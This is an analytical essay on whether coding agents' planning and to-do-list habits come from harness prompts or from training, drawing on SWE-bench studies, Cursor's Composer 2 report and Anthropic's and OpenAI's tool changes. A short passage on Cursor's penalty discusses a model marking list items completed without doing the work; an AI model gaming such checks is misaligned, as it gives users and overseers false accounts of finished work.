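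A second analysis, meant to reduce the role of chance, covered only the issues where a model's outcome had been the same in all three standard runs. Compliance was almost the same as on the full benchmark, and reminders still improved success. Across the four models, the number of cases where a model solved an issue only without a plan fell from 96 to 31, so at least two-thirds of the original cases involved issues whose outcomes varied between standard runs.

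This filter won't remove every chance result. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving an issue under any plan. It will solve the issue three times in a row about half the time. If the plan is then changed, the model still has a one in five chance of failing the next run, and that failure would look like harm from the change. Issues that a model usually fails to solve can produce false gains in the same way.

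### A harder benchmark

If the models had learned the standard workflow from successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, they might follow it less well on unfamiliar problems. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, whose designers chose repositories with licences that make them less likely to appear in training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. V3 and R1 spent most of their effort alternating between navigation and patching, often without reaching validation. Agents also tended to give up early on writing reproduction tests and check their patches with existing tests instead.

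This is consistent with the models having overfitted to the easier benchmark, but the problems were also much harder. The models solved so few of the 266 Python tasks that the analysis covers only the 31 that at least one model solved with the standard plan. That selection favours the standard plan in any comparison of success. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* reports behavioural drift in about 86% of ordinary runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% on SWE-bench Verified, and attributes the difference to harder problems that require longer runs. Difficulty could also explain much of the fall in compliance.

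### What "internalized" can mean

Liu and colleagues say that without a plan, agents fall back on workflows they internalized during training. This is a reasonable description of Devstral-small, but pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could each have taught it these workflows, and experiments on finished models can't distinguish between them.

Devstral-small's training combined fine-tuning on example runs with reinforcement learning. *Devstral* (2025), a technical report by Mistral AI and All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, describes how the developers started from Mistral Small 3 and generated example runs in the OpenHands harness. They fine-tuned the model first on a larger set of runs that passed a basic filter, then only on those that passed the strictest filters. The model then produced new runs, and the developers trained it further with policy optimization,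 a form of reinforcement learning. OpenHands' announcement of the model, also titled *Devstral*, adds that it was "trained to be compatible" with that harness.

OpenHands also prescribes a version of the standard plan. If the example runs included that plan in the prompt, Devstral-small would be an actual case of the possibility raised earlier, that a model learns its order of work from a prompt written for another agent. Deleting the plan from SWE-agent's prompt would then leave the version the model learned in training.

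This history may not apply fully to the model in the study. The technical report covers the first Devstral-Small and an update from July 2025, while Liu and colleagues cite a version from December 2025. For the July update, the developers created various "pseudo-scaffolds" to help the model work in more harnesses. The later model may therefore have learned from more varied prompts, which would make it harder to trace its habits to any one prompt.

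### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a before-and-after pair

V3 and R1 are the study's closest match to a single model before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained base model and used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason at length. If we treat V3 as the earlier checkpoint, this training seems to have done little to make the model work in a more orderly way, since R1 was no more orderly than V3 without a plan and complied less when given one.

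Comparing V3 with R1 does not rule out that reinforcement learning teaches planning, because the two models differ in more than one training stage. V3 went through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the base model, so it is not an earlier checkpoint of R1. R1's reinforcement learning also concentrated on reasoning problems such as mathematics and competitive programming, and might have little effect on how a model works through a repository.

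R1's trouble with tools further weakens the comparison. When the plan omitted reproduction, R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs, about 70% of the total. It wrote the calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't run, and the run ended after repeated errors. With a summary added to the end of the plan, this happened in 413 runs. A run that ends this way gets a low compliance score because the agent never reached the later phases, whether or not it would have followed them. On unresolved issues in the setting without validation, R1's average coverage was 0.20, or less than one phase out of three.

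Liu and colleagues suggest that changes to the plan destabilise R1, and speculate that training for short-term rewards causes this. But a summary comes after all the other work, so having to write one shouldn't make the agent fail at its first tool calls. R1 may be unusually sensitive to the wording of its prompt, or the provider may have handled its tool calls differently between batches of runs. If similar failures occurred when the researchers removed the whole plan, those failures could also explain why R1's performance fell so much.

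The study used the May 2025 version of R1. The January version scored only 0% and 6% as an agent in its two entries on Princeton HAL's leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a smaller version of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 also has an entry at 0% there, so the harness may be partly responsible, but a model that struggles to use its tools is still a poor subject for a test of planning.

Without a written plan, R1 could instead plan in the reasoning it does before acting. The phase labels wouldn't show this, because the program assigns them only to actions. The same applies to GPT-5 mini, another reasoning model. V3 and R1 behaved similarly without a written plan, but that doesn't show they planned equally little.

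### Following a plan and making one

SWE-agent's developers wrote its plan, which is the same for every issue. A model can follow it by recognising the phases and carrying them out, without working out what a particular bug needs. The study mostly measures a mixture of instruction-following and habit when the plan is present, and how closely habit alone resembles the standard workflow when it is absent.

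Making plans and following them can be separate skills. *Plan-and-Act*, by Erdogan and colleagues, describes a system for navigating websites that assigns each skill to a different model. A planner produces high-level steps from the user's goal, and an executor turns those steps into actions on the page. The researchers trained the planner on successful runs that they had annotated with plausible plans. A test in which the harness supplies every plan, as SWE-agent's does, would measure only how well an agent follows plans.

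Hayashi, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement*, come closer to testing both skills in a coding agent. The agent attempts a task, writes a short plan based on what it learned, and receives that plan as guidance for the next attempt. With GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, this gave a 7.2% relative improvement over the mini-SWE-agent baseline. Unlike the plan in SWE-agent, this plan is specific to the task and the model writes it. But the harness still asks for it, and it carries information from the first attempt, such as which file contains the bug. A summary of that attempt with no future steps might have helped as much.

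## What changes when models are trained with planning tools

If a developer trains a model in a harness with a to-do tool, the model may keep making lists when the prompt no longer asks for them, because changing the prompt doesn't undo what the model learned in training.

### Copying lists from example runs

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way for this to happen, because the model learns to copy the to-do lists in its example runs along with everything else. Training makes each output in those runs more probable, given the prompt before it, by minimising

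L(θ) = − Σ_runs Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | x_t)

If x_t still contains the planning prompt during training, the model mostly learns to write a list when a prompt requests one. But if the developer removes the planning prompt before training, the model learns to write a list whenever it sees a similar task.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) did something close to the second. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 1,024 games of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Their prompts, which used 16 different wordings, told the model to plan every K steps, with K drawn at random between 2 and 12 for each game. They then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on these games, but replaced those instructions with a single prompt that lets the model decide when it needs a new plan. The smaller model therefore learned when to plan from games that followed a random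 schedule, without seeing the instructions that set it. Someone watching it play might well think it had worked out the timing itself.

Coding models learn from similar material. For the mid-training of Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen (2026) used a larger model to generate runs in several harnesses, including SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. It discarded runs that failed the task, lacked a proper ending or contained malformed tool calls. A to-do list in a successful run would pass this filter whether or not it had helped. The Claude Code runs probably include such lists, because the harness's prompt contained insistent instructions to write them in 2025, but Qwen doesn't mention lists in its description of the runs or give each harness's share.

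### What reinforcement learning does to a list

Suppose a model begins each task either by writing a list, with probability p, or by going straight to work. Let s_1 be its success rate with a list and s_0 its success rate without one. Let c be whatever the reward deducts for the extra tokens and turns. The expected reward is

J = p(s_1 − c) + (1 − p)s_0

The model's preference for writing a list can be expressed as a score z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training update then moves z in proportion to

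dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(s_1 − s_0 − c)

The last factor determines whether lists become more or less common. Without c, they become more common if they help and hold steady if they make no difference, as described earlier. With c, lists that make no difference fade, and lists that help become more common only if they help by more than c. Using lists can be a disadvantage even without an explicit penalty, because when a harness limits the number of turns, every to-do call leaves one fewer for the work, which can lower s_1.

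The factor p(1 − p) determines the speed. It is about 0.01 when the model writes lists in 1% of runs and 0.25 when it writes them in half, so the update is about 25 times as large in the second case. A planning prompt in the training harness can turn list-writing from a rare behaviour into a common one, which gives reinforcement learning many more chances to test whether it helps.

Later to-do calls are harder to credit correctly. A model ticks off items mostly in runs that are going well, so these calls will appear in many successful runs. Over enough runs, this correlation shouldn't reinforce the calls, because the model would have done equally well from the same point without them. Over a few runs, chance could still strengthen or weaken the model's habit of making them.

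### Cursor's penalty for unfinished lists

Cursor penalised poor tool calls as well as rewarding good code, so its training does not fit this account's assumption that developers reward only the outcome. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained an open model, Kimi K2.5, further on code and then applied reinforcement learning in its own harness, with tools equivalent to those its customers use. The penalised calls included "creating to-do list items and then leaving them unfinished".

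A model can avoid this penalty by finishing the items, by marking them completed without doing the work, or by not writing a list. Cursor presumably wanted the first, but if it checks only the status field, the second would also work. Either way, a list from Composer 2 with every item marked completed is poor evidence that the list guided the work, because Cursor trained the model to leave its lists in that state.

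The effect of such a penalty depends on how the training method compares attempts. Cursor has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. A common version of this method also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all produce correct code, and one loses 0.02 for an unfinished list. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, so that attempt is 0.015 below average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this into −1.73. An attempt that failed outright while the other three succeeded would get the same score, so an unfinished list on an easy task would count as much as a wrong answer on a harder one. Cursor leaves out the division because it magnifies small differences when every attempt is equally correct. If a developer kept it, even a very small penalty could strongly affect how a model handles its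 lists.

Cursor also penalises effort, with the formula

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises more slowly as x grows, so the same to-do list costs more on a short task than on a long one. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for simplicity, a list that adds 3 to x costs 1.29 if the task otherwise needs 3, and 0.30 if it needs 99. If lists help equally on both tasks, a model trained this way should learn to save them for long tasks. It would then seem to follow Claude Code's rule about tasks with three or more steps without having read it.

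Some planning may have moved out of the to-do tool during this training. Cursor noticed the model leaving long chains of thought in code comments, which looks like reasoning that moved there from elsewhere, and says it sometimes adds rewards to discourage this kind of behaviour. At other times the model began to use only the terminal, and a model that did this consistently would also stop calling a to-do tool. When a run is too long for the context window, Composer 2 summarises its own progress, and Cursor applies the run's final reward to those summaries too. If a good summary records what remains to be done, the model may learn to plan in its summaries, and counting to-do calls would not detect that planning.

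Cursor describes Composer 2 as strong at long-term planning. The model's success rate on the company's internal benchmark is 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. But that gain came from a combination of further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the success rate doesn't show how much of it was due to better planning. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on DeepLearning.AI.

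### Do habits carry over to other harnesses?

Qwen's results suggest that much of what a model learns from agent runs is specific to the harness. More mid-training on runs from one harness steadily improved success in that harness, but the gains carried over only weakly to others. Training on OpenHands runs helped little in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent runs helped moderately in OpenHands. Qwen measured success rather than planning, so the habit of keeping lists might transfer better or worse than success did. Still, a model that learned to keep lists in one harness may not keep them in another.

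OpenAI's remark that Codex "has not been trained on" the term ExecPlan suggests that the model can plan in an unfamiliar format on request. But the remark doesn't cover `update_plan`, checklists or design documents in general, any of which could have been in the training data.

### A model that calls missing tools

The bash-only experiment by Fan and colleagues provides more direct evidence that a model can store an interface in its weights. They removed the file, search and web tools, deleted all mention of them from the base instructions, and told the model to do all general work on the files through bash.

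Nemotron-3 30B kept calling tools that weren't available, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs (about 59 of 89). In the table, the first figure is for the full set of tools and the second is for bash only.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | 28.1% → 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | 44.9% → 50.6% |
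| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | 37.1% → 43.8% |

Both of the 30B model's losses were statistically significant, as were the SWE-bench changes for the 550B model and Mistral. If the prompt no longer named the missing tools, the model's calls to them must have come from its weights. Fan and colleagues wrote the harness from scratch, so the 30B model had probably learned a common style of file tool elsewhere, and it kept using that style even when explicitly instructed otherwise.

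Fan and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't say which stage of training produced this habit. The calls to missing tools may not explain the whole fall in success, because switching to bash also removed the automatic checks that follow an edit. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded if the harness had corrected the model after a bad call.

The 550B model had no such trouble. With bash alone, it solved more SWE-bench issues at less than half the cost, and the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54. Mistral did well with bash alone on Terminal-Bench but badly on SWE-bench, where it finished 32.8% of runs without editing a file, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools. With all the tools, it still used bash for 71.9% of its workspace actions on Terminal-Bench and 40.4% on SWE-bench. So a model's reliance on a tool can depend on the kind of task as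 well as on the model.

Because `update_plan` stayed in place, the experiment doesn't show whether a to-do tool can become a habit in the same way. Renaming the tool could test this. If a model called a missing to-do tool and listed its steps in the call, those steps would still be a written plan, but a researcher who counted only valid calls would miss it.

### Training an agent to plan in a game

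After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the Crafter games, Paglieri and colleagues trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding progress in the game. The model could write a plan before any action, and the harness kept the latest plan in its context. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy on the same actions with the plans removed, then trained it with a prompt that allowed only actions. They also tried reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. The scores are average rewards, and higher is better.

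| Training | Without plans | With plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Plans improved the fine-tuned model's score by 0.057 before reinforcement learning and by 0.089 after it, so nearly two-thirds of the final advantage was there before that stage began. Reinforcement learning widened the gap because it raised the planning model's score by 0.044 and the score of the model without plans by only 0.012.

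Without fine-tuning, planning made the model worse. This fits an earlier test in which the same 8B model, before any training, did worse the more often it planned. In the simple account above, s_1 was lower than s_0, so reinforcement learning should have reduced the planning. If output length is a fair guide, it hadn't finished doing so by the end of training. The model still wrote about 10,800 tokens on average, compared with 1,700 for the planning model fine-tuned first. Its prompt included an instruction throughout to make a plan if it didn't have one.

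During reinforcement learning, the model wrote shorter plans and wrote them less often, but its score rose and it seems to have used its plans better. As judged by GPT-5 mini, it completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% after fine-tuning alone, and the share of plans it replaced for a good reason rose from 35% to 41%. Counting only written plans would miss this improvement and suggest that reinforcement learning made the model less inclined to plan.

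Paglieri and colleagues then added a penalty for each token of planning. The model planned even less, and its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had internalized its planning and no longer needed to write plans down. The scores are equally consistent with the model having learned good reactions to the most common situations in Crafter, so that it no longer needed to plan at all.

The amount of written planning also depended on the training settings. In early trials, penalties for invalid actions, long responses and very frequent planning often led the model to stop planning entirely. When Paglieri and colleagues set only a weak constraint on how far reinforcement learning could move the model from its starting point, the model tended to plan only once, at the start of the game. A moderate constraint preserved regular planning.

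The best evidence of plan-guided conduct comes from games in which people wrote the plans. With these plans, the fully trained model finished Crafter by collecting a diamond, which it never did on its own, and it followed the plans more reliably than it had after fine-tuning alone. Having people choose the plans is close to the intervention in the definition of plan-guided conduct. However, this was an uncontrolled demonstration that took about 20 attempts, and it tested whether the model could follow plans, not whether it could make them.

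These experiments show that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together can make a model plan better when a prompt invites it to. They don't measure whether a model would plan without being prompted to, because the planning models always had the planning prompt and the comparison models had a prompt that ruled out plans.

### Training a separate planner

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, trained a planner that takes no actions itself. It reads the task and writes a plan, which goes into the instructions of another model, the executor. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on plans from a stronger model, discarding any plan that made either of two test executors do worse. In the reinforcement learning that followed, each executor attempted the task with and without the plan, and the planner's reward for each was

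R = (1 + α)^(n − m) if the plan improved the result, and 0 otherwise

where n is the number of steps without the plan, m is the number with it, and α was 0.2. If a plan turned a failure after 20 steps into a success after 15, it would earn 1.2^5, or about 2.5. If the executor would have succeeded fully anyway, the plan earned nothing. The planner also earned 1 for using the right format, as much as it earned for a plan that improved one executor's result without saving any steps.

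Here the executors' weights stay fixed, and the planner is rewarded only for the difference its plan makes. In outcome-based training of a coding agent, by contrast, a useless list earns the same credit as the correct patch that follows it.

Si and colleagues tested the planner with GPT-4.1 as the executor on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form:

| Source of the plan | Average score |
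|---|---|
| No plan | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 itself | 79.5 |
| Planner after fine-tuning only | 79.6 |
| Planner rewarded for one executor's results | 81.5 |
| Planner with the full method | 84.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved the planner by 4.4 points with the full reward and by 1.9 points with a plain outcome reward, though a gain that small might be due to chance. This is fair evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to write more useful plans. But the planner only writes plans, so the experiment can't show whether training would make an agent more likely to write one.

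The two test executors allow another comparison. One was the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and the other was a version trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning on the same kinds of task, without a separate planner. The table gives their average scores across a set of simulated science experiments, an online shopping task and ALFWorld.

| Executor | No plan supplied | Plan supplied |
|---|---|---|
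| Before reinforcement learning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 87.6 |

This comparison uses the earlier two-by-two design but measures success instead of the planning rate. A supplied plan raised success by 19.9 points before reinforcement learning and by 4.8 points after it, so the interaction is about −15 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the executor much of what the plan would have provided. The executor may have learned to plan for itself, or it may have learned routines for these tasks that make a plan unnecessary.

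The comparison has some flaws. Si and colleagues prompted the trained executor in a different style, and a model that already scores 82.8 has less room to improve. They also trained the planner specifically to help these two executors. But a difference this large is unlikely to come from the prompts alone, and it gives a plausible reason why a model might stop benefiting from a planning tool after enough training.

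### A habit with one tool or a tendency to plan

A model that learns to write lists inside a harness could be learning at least three things. It could become more inclined to plan in general, more responsive to any request for a plan, or more inclined to use one familiar tool. To see why training in a single harness can't separate them, let the model's score for writing a list be

z = b + r·h + t·u

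Here b is the general tendency, r is the effect of a request and t is the effect of the familiar tool. The harness sets h to 1 if it requests a plan and u to 1 if it offers the tool; otherwise each is 0. If every training run includes both the request and the tool, any update that raises z raises b, r and t by the same amount. In the example below, b, r and t start at −3, 2 and 1, and training adds 1 to each.

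| Harness at test | Lists before training | Lists after training |
|---|---|---|
| Request and familiar tool | 50% | 95% |
| Request but no familiar tool | 27% | 73% |
| Neither | 5% | 12% |

The model now writes lists almost every time in the harness it trained in, but rarely in a bare one. In a real network, the change need not be split equally between t and b. Nearly all of it could be in t, as seems to have happened with the 30B model's file tools, or nearly all of it in b, and the model would behave the same in the training harness.

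Training in several harnesses encourages the model to separate the three. In a harness with no request and no to-do tool, only b affects whether the model writes a list, so training raises b if lists help there and lowers it if they waste turns. Qwen's mixture of harnesses and the "pseudo-scaffolds" used for Devstral may work this way to some extent. Cursor has less need for such variety because it trains Composer 2 for its own product. It removed some tools, which it didn't name, in parts of the training, but otherwise kept the harness as close as possible to the one its customers use. The lists Composer 2 writes in Cursor therefore provide very little evidence about whether it would plan elsewhere.

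## Why developers have begun to switch planning tools off

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped supplying their to-do tools by default, Anthropic for its newer models and OpenAI for all of Codex. If training can give a model much of what a planning tool provides, developers should eventually find that they can do without the tool. The changes could therefore mean that the models had learned to plan for themselves, though the developers also had other reasons, and some of what they did is hard to explain that way.

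### From TodoWrite to no list at all

In Anthropic's article *Seeing like an agent* (10 April 2026), Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team writes that when Claude Code launched, the team realised the model needed a to-do list to stay on track and gave it TodoWrite. The model still often forgot what it had to do, so the team had the harness insert a reminder every five turns.

Better models, by contrast, treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list, even when they had found that the plan needed to change. Anthropic replaced TodoWrite with the Task tools, which let the model edit and delete items, record dependencies between them and share updates with subagents (further agents that handle part of the work).

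Opus 4.5 had become much better at using subagents, but they had no good way to share a TodoWrite list. Tasks added support for coordination, since each item can have an owner and a record of which other items block it. The ability to alter a list can't have been the main improvement, because every TodoWrite call already rewrote the whole list and could change or drop any item.

The complaint about reminders is informal, but it bears on whether plans guide what models do, because a model that sticks to a list it should abandon is letting the list affect its actions. Lists therefore seem to have influenced the later models more than the earlier ones, at least when reminders accompanied them. But the later models may just have been more obedient to anything the harness inserted, and Anthropic gives no counts that would help distinguish the two explanations.

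In July 2026, the Korean edition of Anthropic's documentation still described the Task tools as the default from version 2.1.142 of Claude Code, without limiting this to certain models. By 24 November, Anthropic had limited the default to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, starting with version 2.1.268. That version probably came out between those two dates, although the translation may have lagged behind the English edition.

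Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. This doesn't explain how subagents should coordinate without one, and coordination had been a main argument for the Task tools a few months earlier. Perhaps subagents now coordinate through ordinary messages or files.

The cut-off also doesn't cleanly separate models that need lists from models that don't. Anthropic's article praising Opus 4.5 already described lists as limiting, yet Claude Code keeps the tools for Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Because Claude Code withholds the tools from any model whose name it doesn't recognise, a company that runs Sonnet 4.6 under a custom name might lose them, while a company that runs the same weights under a recognised name keeps them.

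### Codex's planner, on and then off

In September 2025, Codex's planning tool, `update_plan`, was still optional in at least some runs. Dylan (2025), in *[exec] add include-plan-tool flag and print it nicely*, added a setting that let the model use it in `codex exec`, the command for running Codex without an interactive session. Four weeks later, OpenAI put the tool in every session. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI merged a change that made the tool opt-in, and released it the next day.

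OpenAI moved from an optional planning tool to a compulsory one and back in less than a year. The return to an optional tool may not show that the models had outgrown it. By the same reasoning, the October change to a compulsory tool would show that they had come to need it more, which is hard to believe because they were presumably improving throughout. Defaults can also change for engineering reasons. The October commit, as copied in *Agent IDE*, removed planning switches from four parts of the code, and much of its purpose may have been to simplify the code.

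Vaughan describes two problems that the 2026 change addresses. First, teams had begun to connect Codex to outside task trackers such as Linear and Jira. The model sometimes updated Codex's own plan, sometimes the tracker and sometimes both, so the two could show different states of the same work. Second, calls to `update_plan` waste tokens when Codex reviews code automatically, because nobody is looking at the plan.

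Vaughan traces the first problem to a request on Codex's issue tracker titled "Allow disabling the built-in update_plan tool independently". Judging by its title, the request was for an option to turn the tool off, which OpenAI could have added while leaving the tool on for everyone else. Vaughan doesn't quote any explanation from OpenAI for going further.

Vaughan also recommends keeping the tool on in long interactive sessions that have no outside tracker. Vaughan expects that without a stored plan, the model will lose track of its work when Codex shortens the history and start repeating finished steps. This prediction is useful because it can be checked against the agent's actions rather than its lists. If `update_plan` was important for preventing this repetition, repeated steps should have become more common in long sessions from version 0.152.0 onwards.

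Neither problem has anything to do with models becoming better at planning. The scope of the change also suggests that better planning wasn't the reason for it, since Vaughan describes one default for the whole program. If OpenAI had thought that only its newest models could manage without the tool, it could have set the default by model, as Anthropic did. Codex already comes with separate instructions for separate models. But OpenAI may have decided that every model it still supported was good enough to work without the tool. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.152.0* (2026), the same release dropped the identifier for o1, an older reasoning model.

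### What developers kept

In March 2026, Anthropic described how it simplified another harness, an experimental one for building whole applications. The original version, used with Opus 4.5, had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator built the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running application in a browser, scored it, and failed the sprint if any score fell below a threshold.

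Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator also agreed in writing what would count as finished. When the author asked for a program for making retro games, the planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, and the agreement for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. The game worked, unlike the one a single agent built from the same request, but the run cost over 20 times as much.

The author first tried to simplify this harness with radical cuts, but couldn't match the original results. The author then tried removing one component at a time and, with Opus 4.6, removed the sprint structure first. Without it, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The complete run took about four hours and cost $124.

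This is far from a controlled ablation. The application and the model were both different. The author also moved the evaluator from the end of each sprint to the end of the build, and added instructions on how to build AI features. Without a run of Opus 4.6 that kept the sprints, we can't tell whether they had become useless or would have improved the new program. The evaluator still found serious gaps in the program. For example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything.

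More importantly for the question of planning, the planner stayed in the harness. When given only the short request, the generator started building without first specifying the work and produced an application with fewer features. This is a rare direct observation of what a strong model does when the harness doesn't prompt it to plan, and it is evidence against a strong tendency to plan.

I wouldn't put much weight on this evidence. The planner had instructions to be ambitious, so some of the missing features may reflect a lack of ambition, and the generator could have planned a smaller application in its reasoning. Anthropic had also claimed at launch that Opus 4.6 "plans more carefully", and the author judged from the logs that the generator planned the music program well once it had a specification. A model could easily be good at planning from a specification and still not write one unless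 asked.

Anthropic removed one kind of planning support for Opus 4.6 but kept another, the to-do tools in Claude Code.

Plan modes, meanwhile, remain in demand. GitHub (2026) added one to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, in January 2026 and called it one of users' most requested features. Codex has an option to clear the conversation and start work on an approved plan, which OpenAI fixed in November 2026 so that the new session receives the full plan, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Plan modes are likely to survive even as better models make to-do tools unnecessary, because people who want to check what an agent intends to do before it changes any files need a visible plan, however well the model plans.

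Cursor is in a different position from both companies because it penalised Composer 2 for unfinished to-do lists during training. Removing the to-do tool would make the harness less like the one the model trained in, so Cursor has a reason to keep the tool that has little to do with whether Composer 2 can plan.

### Other reasons to remove a list

Cost alone could be reason enough to switch a planning tool off, though a tool's description costs very little once it is cached. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) puts the price of cached input, the part of a prompt that a model provider has already processed, at 10% of the normal price. The TodoWrite description of June 2025 was over a thousand words, or perhaps 1,300 tokens, so once cached it cost about as much per turn as 130 uncached tokens.

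The calls can cost much more, because the harness resends the whole history for each call that takes its own turn. With a history of 50,000 cached tokens, each such turn costs as much as 5,000 ordinary tokens, so the 15 Task calls for a list of five items would cost as much as 75,000. A model that combines its to-do calls with other calls in the same turn avoids most of this expense. Planning can also save money, as it did on SWE-bench Verified for the two strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested, so a developer would have to measure the net cost for each model.

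Models have also become better at retaining information over long runs. Anthropic reports results on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts, with models summarising their own past context when it grew too long. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of how much room it had for this. Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same harness, so the improvement came from the models, although they may have become better at searching as well as at summarising.

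A to-do list is partly a form of memory, so a model that remembers its task well has less need for one. If training improved only the model's memory, it could have made the tool unnecessary without teaching the model to plan. This possibility is easy to miss because success wouldn't fall when the developer removed the tool, whether the model had learned to plan or had only become better at remembering its task.

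Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be approaching its context limit. Anthropic's harness for long tasks dealt with this by clearing the context and starting a fresh agent with a written handoff, which was in effect a plan because it set out the state of the work and the next steps. Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and the handoffs with them. The removal of these written plans is therefore not evidence for or against the model's ability to plan.

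A model can also plan elsewhere when the planning tool is off. Vaughan says that without `update_plan` the model will still reason about its tasks in its "scratchpad", which is plausible, though he offers no evidence. A plan could also go in a notes file. Anthropic compared the files that two models had kept after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town, and two of its 31 files contained almost the same notes on caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files, sorted into directories, including one of lessons from its own failures. Those notes mostly record what the model had learned, but a model that keeps useful notes without a dedicated tool could keep a plan in the same way.

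Outside trackers are a more certain case of displacement, because the user arranges it. Vaughan suggests standing instructions that require Codex to create a Linear issue before each new task, update the issue's status during the work and keep no internal plan. The agent would then write about as many plans as before, but a count of `update_plan` calls would be zero. The plans would still be poor evidence about training, because the agent would be writing them at the request of the user's prompt instead of OpenAI's.

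### How good are these natural experiments?

In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control changes a possible cause for some cases and not for others, ideally for reasons unrelated to the outcome. These product changes partly fit this description, and the Codex change is the simpler of the two. The same weights ran with the planning tool under version 0.151 and without it under 0.152.0, so comparing the versions would estimate Y11 − Y10, the effect of the harness on a finished model. The comparison can't be used to learn about training, because training was the same in both versions.

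Even the harness effect would be uncertain, because the release also limited how much output individual tools can return. Vaughan points out that removing the planning text may change when Codex shortens a long history, which could affect success by itself. Users who valued the plans will also tend to turn the tool back on after the update, so later sessions without it will come disproportionately from people who never needed it.

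Comparing an older model with a newer one under Claude Code's current defaults means changing both the model and the harness. The newer model could therefore write fewer lists even if training had made it more inclined to plan, as in the earlier example of the prompt-driven model.

A better comparison uses both groups of models and both versions of Claude Code. The older models kept their tools when version 2.1.268 arrived, so the change in their scores measures the effect of the rest of the update. Suppose a newer model that was already available solved 70% of a set of tasks before the update and 71% after it, while an older model went from 60% to 62%. The newer model gained one point less, so losing the tools would appear to have lowered its score by about one point. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that nothing else in the update helped one group more than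 the other, which may be false if Anthropic was tuning the harness for its newest models at the time.

Anthropic could run this comparison on its own usage data, and anyone with both versions could approximate it with a benchmark. Neither Anthropic nor Vaughan gives before-and-after figures with the changes.

Even without such figures, the decisions are some evidence. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has good reason not to make it worse, so it presumably believed that newer models would lose little without a to-do tool, and it is in a better position than outsiders to know. But the same would be true of a model that plans in hidden reasoning, one that remembers its task well, or one that reacts competently to each result. The removal of the tools is therefore hardly any evidence of which of these the newer models are.

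### What an observer would see

One of these updates can change a log a great deal even when the model stays the same. The table lists the default tools in applications built on Claude Code's harness, as far as Anthropic's documentation shows.

| Claude Code version | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.1.142 | TodoWrite | TodoWrite |
| From 2.1.142 | Task tools | Task tools |
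| From 2.1.268 | Task tools | None |

A researcher counting TodoWrite calls would have seen the count drop to zero for every model at version 2.1.142, although the models were still making lists with the Task tools. If the researcher had also counted Task tool calls, the count for newer models would have dropped to zero again at 2.1.268, but neither drop would mean that the models had stopped planning.

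Researchers can easily mistake which version of Claude Code they are testing, because a Python application takes its tools from whichever copy it runs. Two researchers with the same version of Anthropic's Python package may therefore be testing different harnesses.

Codex users had little warning. Vaughan calls the new default the release's largest change in behaviour but the least prominent in its notes, and the short changelog at Tech Dev Notes doesn't mention it. After the update, a model may stop updating its plan without any error message. Vaughan is inconsistent about what happens to a plan that the user has approved in plan mode. In one passage the panel disappears, and in another it stays on screen as first approved, with no steps ever ticked off. If the second account is right, a user could think an agent was ignoring the plan when it was following it.

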